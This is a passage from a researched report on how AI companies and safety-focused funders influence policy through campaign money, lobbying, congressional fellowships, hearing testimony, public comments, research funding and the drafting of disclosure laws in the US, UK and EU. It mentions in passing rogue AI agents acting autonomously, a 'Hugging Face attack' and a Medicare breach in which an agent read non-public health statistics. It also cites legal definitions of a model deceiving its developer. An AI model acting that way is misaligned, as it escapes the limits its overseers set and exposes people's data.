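Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives the best-known total, reporting that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The Center, which wants stricter campaign finance law, presents the money as one industry's effort to buy favourable policy. But the total includes Anthropic's donations, so it combines money given to groups on opposite sides of the fight over regulation.

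Some of the spending is also hard to trace. Nonprofits in both networks can keep their donors secret, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that Leading the Future's two party committees had used shell companies to hide what they bought (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept later traced more than $30 million from the network to new Delaware corporations. The network did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

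### Who pays for the warnings?

People who warn about superintelligence have rich donors too. The most important has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found CSET, the centre where Helen Toner later worked. It has also funded Redwood Research, one of the two groups that reviewed the Hugging Face attack. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million.

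In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries. Critics thought these fellows were steering Congress towards speculative disasters and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also suspected a commercial motive, because a licensing system for advanced AI could protect the leading developers from new competitors. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

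Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that its fellows answered to the offices they worked for. Its defenders add that Congress has few technical staff and that an office can turn down a fellow or ignore the fellow's advice.

That reply answers the charge that Horizon gives its fellows instructions, but the critics' concern could be valid even if it gives none. A programme whose donors and staff worry about catastrophic risk will probably attract applicants who share the worry. The fellows could then influence an office by sincerely choosing which papers to summarise. That would fit Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free labour and would also be a form of agenda-setting.

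The commercial part of the charge is weaker, because donors worried about AI before Anthropic existed, and some of the groups they fund want to stop Anthropic from building superintelligence at all. Personal and financial ties to Anthropic are still a good reason for disclosure. The complaint about speculation is also weaker than it was, because congressional aides can now brief senators on a real event, the Hugging Face attack, although it does not prove that superintelligence would be fatal.

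In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The objection that an interested donor pays Horizon fellows' salaries applies at least as strongly here, since Congress might regulate these companies.

### Comparing like with like

Public First outspent its rival, Leading the Future, on elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about elections when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But Public First outspent its rival largely with help from Anthropic, an AI company that provided half of Public First Action's $80 million. Without that money, Public First Action would have raised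 about $40 million, against the $125 million that Scripps News reports for Leading the Future.

Steinhauser is closer to the truth about registered lobbying. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* finds that groups working on AI risk and civil rights typically spend in the low six figures a year on lobbying. If such a group spends $200,000 a year, Anthropic spent ten times that in one quarter, and Meta's 2025 budget was about 130 times that. But not all company spending opposes oversight. Anthropic sometimes lobbies for the rules these groups want, as OpenAI did when it asked officials to preserve CAISSI's power.

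Grants are harder to compare. Comparing CSET's $55 million with Meta's $26 million would be misleading, because CSET spent the money on research over several years, and American charities are allowed to do only limited lobbying. The fair comparison would be with what companies spend on policy research, gifts to think tanks and public relations, but they do not have to publish those sums. Foundations usually have to list their grants in tax returns, so funding for warnings about AI is easier to trace than much of the funding for reassurances.

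Counting people may be more useful than counting dollars for judging what officials hear. Six companies paid 324 lobbyists in one quarter, far more than the number of AI fellows in Congress. But most of those lobbyists also work on other subjects and visit many offices, while a fellow works in one office every day and may be the only person there who reads a system card.

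## Who supplies the evidence at hearings and consultations?

Lobbying reports show how much a company spent but not what it told officials. Comments on proposed rules and testimony at hearings are more revealing because anyone can read them, and researchers have begun to study those about AI. Records of private meetings show who else officials meet, but little of what those people say.

### What 2,664 comments cited

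Tran and colleagues examined public comments sent to American federal agencies about AI. They searched official notices for terms such as "large language model" and "artificial general intelligence", and kept 40 consultations that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These drew 13,698 comments. They dropped more than 10,000 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with near-identical copies from mass campaigns. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664, more than any other group.

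A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations. To check the results, the researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. The model had found 90% of the sentences that contained a citation, and 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. It extracted 26,540 citations that the researchers could classify. Just over half were to websites, about a fifth each to research articles and government documents, and the rest to laws and court cases. The AI tool that assigned organisations to industries was less reliable. It got 84 of 100 test cases right, and such mistakes would tend to blur real differences between groups.

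Longer comments cite more, so Tran and colleagues compared groups at equal length. They used a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely. It also allows for organisations that always cite heavily and for consultations that attract more citations than others. Their result amounts to a formula:

expected citations = 4.01 × r × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

A business comment of typical length cites about four sources (r = 1), while a university comment of the same length cites nearly ten (r = 2.40). Because of the exponent, doubling a comment's length also multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business would need to write about twice as much as a university to cite as many sources.

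The table gives r for each group, first for all citations and then for three kinds of source. An asterisk marks a figure that is not statistically distinguishable from the business rate.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
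| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. Extraction errors are very unlikely to have produced a gap that large unless almost all of them affected one group.

Citations probably matter to the officials who read comments. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. But a university can cite ten papers and still be wrong or miss the point, and a developer can accurately describe its own unpublished test without citing anything.

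### Do companies mainly cite themselves?

Earlier research on public health consultations found that the food industry cited its own evidence more than other commenters did, so Tran and colleagues expected the same of businesses here. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but that share was not reliably different from the share in other groups.

Of 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. An official who reads many AI consultations may therefore repeatedly see research from the same organisations, most of which are not companies.

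Of the research articles that businesses cited, 15.6% were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but these figures from their results contradict that. About 64% of the businesses' citations to their own articles were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The 64% figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues offer it as a lead for further study.

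Preprints made up 42% of all citations to research, and no group relied on them significantly more than businesses did. By the time of the analysis, 43.5% of the preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Agency staff therefore often have to judge a paper's quality themselves. A high share of preprints is not a sign of manipulation, because officials who waited for peer review would have little current evidence on AI.

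### Does this rule out information capture?

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators just by submitting comments full of complex information. Companies' comments contain less technical literature than other comments, whereas one would expect them to contain more if companies were using this tactic.

That is good evidence against the version of the theory in which companies overwhelm officials with references, but weaker evidence against other versions. Tran and colleagues hold length constant, so their regression does not show which group sent the most pages, and according to the theory, a large volume of material is what overwhelms officials. A comment can also be hard to check because it cites so little. If a company asserts without a source that a testing rule would be unworkable, the official has nothing to look up.

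Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally about their own experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, the business row in the table understates the evidence that industry as a whole supplies. But the associations did not cite significantly more research than companies did, so combining the two would not close the gap with universities.

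The paper describes 40 consultations, but its regression by type of source lists only 26. The sample leaves out consultations that led to no government response, including any that an agency abandoned under pressure. It covers AI policy of every kind, so most of the comments probably don't mention superintelligence. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the citations changed any official's mind, and they point out that companies have other ways to reach officials, including lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

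### Who testified to the Senate

At a hearing, unlike a consultation, the committee chooses who speaks. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified over about 15 hours.

Leach's list of the 21 witnesses supports a milder claim than her statement that they "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. She labels eight of them only as technology industry. These include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, but also the heads of three small companies who spoke about election deepfakes. Five more witnesses have a past or present tie to the industry, bringing the total to 13. But those five include William Saunders, who had left OpenAI over safety, and Yoshua Bengio. Counting Saunders as an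 industry voice would obscure what senators learned from him. The other eight were four academics, three representatives of media companies or their associations, and one state official.

Leach grouped what people said into themes and found three accounts of AI that industry witnesses offered and senators repeated. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out Altman's qualification.

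In the second account, AI is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the "genie is already out of the bottle". Blumenthal said some experts wanted to pause AI development, but he did not think a pause would happen. Of the three accounts, this one bears most directly on superintelligence, because a senator who believes its development can't be stopped has little reason to ask for evidence on whether to stop it.

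Leach calls the third account AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building a technology that carries American values and that heavy regulation would help China.

Leach shows convincingly that companies and senators shared these ideas, but not that the senators got them from the companies. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons also worried about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, well before most of the industry witnesses Leach quotes on the subject. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, which put the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who has spent years warning about AI's dangers.

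A thematic reading can show which ideas people voiced and how they used them in arguments. Leach does not report how often each idea came up or was challenged, so a reader cannot tell whether her examples are typical. She also began with theories about hidden power and about how beliefs in technological progress shape policy, which made her more likely to notice some things than others. She regards much of the talk about AGI as hype that distracts from present harms such as discrimination and energy use. Someone worried about superintelligence could read the same transcripts and complain that the warnings from Bengio and Russell got too little attention.

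### Other witnesses, before and since

Senator Schumer's nine forums in the autumn of 2023 reached more senators than these hearings did. The first brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and other technology leaders together with union and civil rights leaders. The forums were closed to the press and public, so there is no full transcript to analyse as Leach analysed the hearings.

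Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2025 and 2026, and the mix of witnesses varies a great deal between hearings. In May 2025, all four witnesses at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race were technology executives: Altman, Smith and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. The next month, a House committee heard Mark Beall warn about superintelligence, and also heard from a defence analyst and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark. Hawley's subcommittee heard from Kokotajlo in September 2026.

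The subject of a hearing therefore strongly affects which evidence committee members get. Committees invite executives to hearings about competition with China, and researchers who study loss of control to hearings about that. A senator on the Commerce Committee and one on Hawley's subcommittee could each attend every hearing their own panel holds and come away with very different ideas of what the experts think.

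### Private meetings in Britain

British ministers often meet technology companies in private. In January 2026 the Guardian published an analysis, summarised by Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, of two years of ministers' meetings up to October 2025. Technology companies and their lobby groups attended at least 639 meetings, compared with 75 for groups campaigning to protect children online. Google alone had more than 100, and the trade association TechUK met ministers more than once every eight working days. The government replied that regular contact with the companies was vital for economic growth and public services.

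Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, met technology companies 28 times in the second half of 2024, around 70% more than his predecessor, according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*. The government also invited Google's AI chief to "sense check" Labour's plans for AI weeks after the general election. Kyle defended himself by saying he was "doing the job". A minister who wants to understand advanced AI has to talk to the people who build it, but that would not explain why he should see so much less of everyone else. Even the trade body for Britain's own AI companies complained that nobody was listening to it.

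mySociety's *Opening up government ministers’ meetings with lobbyists* (2023) describes a service that helps people to ask for a meeting's agenda and list of attendees, which departments do not usually publish. Such requests sometimes succeed. Records that Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) obtained show that Kyle met someone from Anthropic in January, February and March 2025. They discussed energy, international AI summits and, in one meeting, the government's decision to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

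On 10 February Kyle also met Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and asked for a further conversation about AGI. None of the other records comes as close to superintelligence, and Kyle raised the subject himself. His request counts against the idea that he passively listened to whatever companies wanted to tell him. Such records can settle little, though, because they do not include what Hassabis told him about AGI or whether Kyle checked it with anyone outside the company.

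British rules require ministers and senior civil servants to declare meetings with companies, but exempt political advisers. Varun Chandra, Keir Starmer's business adviser, met senior people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025, and at least four of the meetings covered changes to regulation. According to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*, it took a year of freedom of information requests to confirm the meetings.

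Companies also gain access by hiring people from government. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption counted 38 ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers who took jobs at companies working in AI between July 2024 and September 2026. UA.News' *UK government held 137 meetings with businesses on data centres* reports that nine of them came from the technology department, including some from AI policy. These people know what officials do and do not understand about AI, which is useful to a company whether it wants to inform officials or steer them.

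### Private meetings in Brussels

The European Commission publishes the meetings that its senior people and, more recently, its managers hold with lobbyists. In the first half of 2025, technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. AI regulation and the code of practice for general-purpose AI were often on the agenda.

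Businesses dominate access to the European Commission on most subjects. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) finds that only 16% of the Commission's lobby meetings involved non-governmental organisations, and that 84 of the 100 organisations with the most meetings represented corporate interests. These figures cover lobbying on all subjects, so they show the general pattern in Brussels rather than one specific to AI.

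Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting of the code of practice. The companies that would have to follow the code attended separate workshops with the experts drafting it. These workshops had a practical purpose, because the drafters needed to know what developers could measure. But civil society groups could not answer claims made in workshops they did not attend, so the drafters lost much of the benefit of hearing from rival advocates.

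European records, like British ones, don't show what evidence companies present in private meetings. In a request to the Commission, the campaigner Olivier Hoedeman listed the published subject of a meeting between IBM and a commissioner's office as "Artificial Intelligence, data protection, Digital Fairness Act". He had to ask for documents to learn anything more. A company that cites almost nothing in a public comment might bring excellent evidence to a private meeting, or it might make claims there that it would never put in writing. The public record would be the same either way.

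### Who produces the research?

AI companies produce much of the research that officials and witnesses can cite. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading developers with six American universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025, these institutions published 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. The universities published about twice as many as the companies, but other researchers cited the company papers far more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities.

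The comparison covers only 11 institutions, so it does not show industry's share of the whole field. Citation counts also do not measure whether a paper is right, and a company's paper may be cited often because the company built a widely used model.

Company research concentrated on testing models and making them behave as intended before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion, and only 6% of the universities' papers did. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes. They think companies pay too little attention to harms their products are already causing.

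Companies appear to be doing more research relevant to superintelligence than one would expect if they were simply suppressing it, and they publish some of it. But there is some evidence that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons.

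Industry also influences research that universities publish. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) report that 27.65% of papers published from 2000 to 2024 on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, had at least one author with an industry affiliation. In 2024 the share was more than a third. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite a study which found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

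Funding can distort what officials read without corrupting any researcher. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists who already hold views it likes and doesn't interfere with their work. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers think a risk is small, and each of the 100 writes two papers a year. If a company's grants allow those 30 to write six papers each, they will produce 180 of that year's 320 papers. An official who surveyed the literature would find that most papers described the risk as small, although 70% of the researchers disagreed and nobody had changed their mind. The same arithmetic applies to foundations that fund people who are worried about AI.

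Bak-Coleman and colleagues take most of their examples from social media. In one, Meta's researchers accepted a fairly weak standard of statistical significance when they looked for benefits to users' well-being, but Meta and academics applied a stricter one when they studied the 2020 election. They found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform, and dismissed it as not significant, though it would have passed the weaker test. Strict corrections are good practice in a study that tests many outcomes at once, so the complaint is about inconsistency. An AI developer has similar freedom when it decides what score on a dangerous-skills test should count as a warning.

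In a more serious allegation, four Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual-reality headsets. They also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta said any such deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. If the employees are right, Meta chose not to learn something it might have to disclose.

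Readers often cannot tell who paid for a paper. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's money. The comparison is rough because it is between people and papers. Disclosure also fails in work written for policymakers. Casper and colleagues found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the commercial ties of five of its 17 authors, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta.

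Companies also comment on the summaries that governments commission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and about 30 from civil society, although one of those is NASSCOM, which represents India's technology companies. Reviewers can point out errors but do not decide the report's content.

Even a balanced body of research may not reach every legislator. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of the research used by congressional committees and think tanks on each side of American politics. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. The analysis covered science in general, but if legislators treat AI research the same way, a new finding about the risks could be public, accurate and independent of industry and still reach only one party.

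## Has lobbying changed lawmakers' views or the laws on disclosure?

Disclosure laws affect part of what officials learn about AI, regardless of the research they read. If lobbying keeps governments uninformed, its effects should show in how these laws change between the first draft and the last. Anyone can compare the drafts, but it is much harder to show that a company caused the changes.

The best evidence that lobbying had an effect is a document in which a company asks for a change that lawmakers then make. A participant's account is weaker evidence, because sponsors of bills like to seem reasonable and lobbyists like to seem effective. Timing alone is weaker still, because a company may lobby for a change that lawmakers were going to make anyway.

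### Did IBM and Meta talk lawmakers out of their fears?

*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, by Brendan Bordelon (Politico, May 2024), described a loosely coordinated campaign, led by IBM and Meta, which argued that AI was less an existential danger than a business opportunity. Bordelon wrote that the campaign had "already caused key lawmakers to back off some of their more worried rhetoric".

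One of his examples was Representative Ted Lieu, who had written in a New York Times essay in January 2023 that AI freaked him out. By the spring of 2024, Lieu was co-chairing the House task force on AI and doubted that Congress had to crack down on advanced models. He told Politico that being scared was not enough reason to legislate, and that he would first need to know which danger a law was meant to prevent.

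This explanation fits Lieu's record. In April 2023 he had co-sponsored a bill against a specific threat, AI launching nuclear weapons without human control. But a lobbyist who wanted to delay regulation would also want legislators to ask for proof of harm first, so Lieu's answer does not rule out the campaign's influence. The evidence that the campaign influenced him is mostly timing.

Politico has better evidence of contact in the case of Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, he said that more of his colleagues were questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous, and he dismissed the idea of an army of evil robots. But he had already told the New York Times in March 2023 that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that evil robots were not the main danger. According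 to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), he entered AI contests as a teenager and later earned a master's degree at UCLA. IBM cannot have given him an opinion he already held, though it may have helped him spread it.

Both men have since moved towards regulation. On 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI's post about the Hugging Face attack, Lieu said "I am still freaked out by AI" and that it had accelerated much faster than he had thought possible, according to *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). On 23 July he introduced his "kill switch" bill, warning that powerful AI systems can "go rogue", as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports. The same day, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside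 audits of the largest developers.

If lobbying reassured lawmakers in 2024, the effect wore off while AI companies spent far more on lobbying than before. A two-year delay could still matter, but it probably did not stop Congress from passing a law, since Congress passed almost nothing on AI safety in those years.

In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Craig Albright, a lobbyist for the Software Alliance, called educating Congress "the primary thing that we do." The trade group's members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026), Shaw reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and some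 of the aides worked for members who would help decide whether to do so. The trip is good evidence that the companies had access to congressional aides, but not of what the aides came to believe.

### California's vetoed bill

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a State Senate analysis, an early version would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to review developers' annual safety certifications.

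On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if she and her colleagues amended it. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the company wanted California to hold developers responsible for catastrophes rather than punish them before any harm had happened. On 15 August the committee passed an amended bill. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the amendments dropped the planned division, removed criminal penalties for perjury and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety.

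Anthropic confirmed in a second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom, that the division's power to issue prescriptive guidance had been one of its central concerns. Wiener said in Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. This is the best-documented American case because the company's letter, the change to the bill and the sponsor's explanation are consistent.

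Some of the changes might have happened without Anthropic. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for a group that backed the bill, credited the changes to conversations with academics and open-source developers as well as industry. The exemption for people who spend less than $10 million adapting an open-source model did little for Anthropic, whose models are closed.

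The amendments weakened the state's ability to understand developers' reports more than its right to receive them. The amended bill still required developers to report serious incidents and hire outside auditors, but it dropped the office that would have employed people to read what they sent. The state would also have had less assurance that the reports were true. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* notes that companies would no longer have described their safety tests under threat of perjury.

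Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that the company was not certain of this and still disliked parts of the auditing rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies supported it.

Several members of Congress opposed it too. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but wrote that "substantial problems" remained. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto, it cited a letter by one of those Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, and a statement by Representative Ro Khanna. Business lobbyists were therefore taking arguments from politicians as well as giving arguments to them.

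Ghaffary (2024) reported that the Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, writing that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger and that smaller, specialised models might be just as risky. If taken at face value, this was an argument for a broader law, which the companies did not want. The case that lobbying caused the veto rests on timing and on how many powerful opponents the bill had. A veto was not the usual outcome, since Newsom vetoed fewer than one in five of the bills he received that year.

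### Its successor, SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. Their June 2025 report recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener had already introduced SB 53 in January, at first only as a statement of intent to legislate on frontier AI. At the end of February he added a public computing cluster and protection for whistleblowers, and in July he added requirements to publish safety plans, report incidents and, from 2030, undergo outside audits. The legislature dropped the audits in September, and Newsom signed the bill at the end of that month.

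| | SB 1047 as first written | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Annual certification, under penalty of perjury | Published with redactions | Published, with a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Frontier Model Division | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; if lives are in imminent danger, within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as a law enforcement or public safety agency |
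| Outside audits | None, until a committee proposed them in June 2024 | Every year | None |
| Risks from internal use | No separate report | No separate report | Confidential summaries, to the Office of Emergency Services |

The provision in the last row was once stronger. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, late amendments exempted assessments of models that developers use internally from the public disclosure rules and required developers to send confidential summaries to the emergency office instead. State officials therefore receive information about internal models that SB 1047 would not have required developers to report separately, but members of Congress, other states and outside researchers do not.

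Companies were again divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it, though some of these positions may predate the last amendments, according to the analysis. In August, OpenAI suggested that California treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a federal testing agreement. The final law does not do that, but it lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

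Technology companies had fought mandatory audits before, so their opposition plausibly led to these being dropped, but the only evidence is the timing. Wiener may also have been willing to give up the audits because they would not have begun until 2030 and he badly needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill.

SB 53 probably would not have required anyone to report the Medicare breach to California. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to make it deceive, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads non-public health statistics and harms nobody seems to fit neither rule. Lobbying need not explain this gap, because the legislators who wrote the law in 2025 may have had rarer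 and worse events in mind.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, it required developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Repeat violations could cost $30 million. Andreessen Horowitz and the trade group Tech:NYC opposed it, and Anthropic had doubts about some of the details.

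Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it. She had first proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. The compromise, which the legislature enacted in early 2026, keeps the 72-hour deadline and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum fine to $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

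The amendment probably also reduced the number of incidents that developers will report to New York. The version the legislature passed required them to report a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. The summer's rogue agents fit that description fairly well. The amended law follows California's narrower definition more closely.

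Leading the Future announced its campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, in November 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do about the bill. According to Sludge (2026), most of the group's advertisements for and against candidates did not mention AI, so they could hardly change what voters thought about it. But other politicians knew why the group had picked Bores.

Documents show that much of the amended text came from California's law, but not that a company asked Hochul to copy it. She might well have done so without being asked. If she wanted an AI law that businesses could accept, one they already complied with was an obvious model. President Trump had also just ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws, and two large states with similar laws would be harder to defeat one at a time.

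Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, said Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois bills before they passed. Both companies took part in the negotiations over Illinois' SB 315. Yet that law goes further than California's or New York's by requiring annual independent audits, from 2028, of whether developers follow its safeguards.

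Illinois therefore suggests that companies do not always use their part in negotiations to reduce disclosure. They may have helped to write audit requirements they could easily meet, and neither Kern's remark nor the account of the negotiations identifies which wording was theirs. But regulators will get an outside check that they would not have had in 2025. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that similar state laws could become a national standard before Congress acts. Kern thought companies would resist a federal bill based on those laws less, since they had already helped to shape the requirements.

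### Europe

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models and regulated AI mainly by how people used it. In September 2022, as legislators debated whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, OpenAI argued in a paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself.

Time magazine obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023. The magazine reported that several changes OpenAI had proposed later appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved. This evidence is of the same quality as Anthropic's letters to California. But Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and the Commission's approach from the start had been to regulate AI by its use, so Parliament might have made the changes without OpenAI's proposals.

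Parliament then added separate duties for the models themselves. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models and preferred codes of conduct. Mistral, a French AI developer, had lobbied for this position with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had invested in the company. Given Mistral's interest and O's contacts, the lobbying probably influenced the governments, though those that wanted national AI champions had their own reasons to oppose binding rules.

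They did not succeed. The final Act, agreed in December 2023, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, unless the model is free, open-source and poses no systemic risk. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

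The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed steps. A developer that signs it sends the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of its most powerful models. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The public may get only summaries, and only where these are needed to deal with systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

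The drafters wrote several versions over about eight months. Later ones gave developers more ways to avoid an outside evaluation, for example if a model was similar to one already shown to be safe. Companies had asked for more flexibility and had their own workshops with the drafters, so the changes fit the campaigners' complaint about privileged access. But qualified evaluators were scarce, so the drafters would have had to allow some exemption regardless of who lobbied them.

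### Who may report from inside

Disclosure laws depend on companies to notice and report their own failures. Whistleblower laws give officials another source of information. In the United States, these laws mostly protect employees who report something illegal, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

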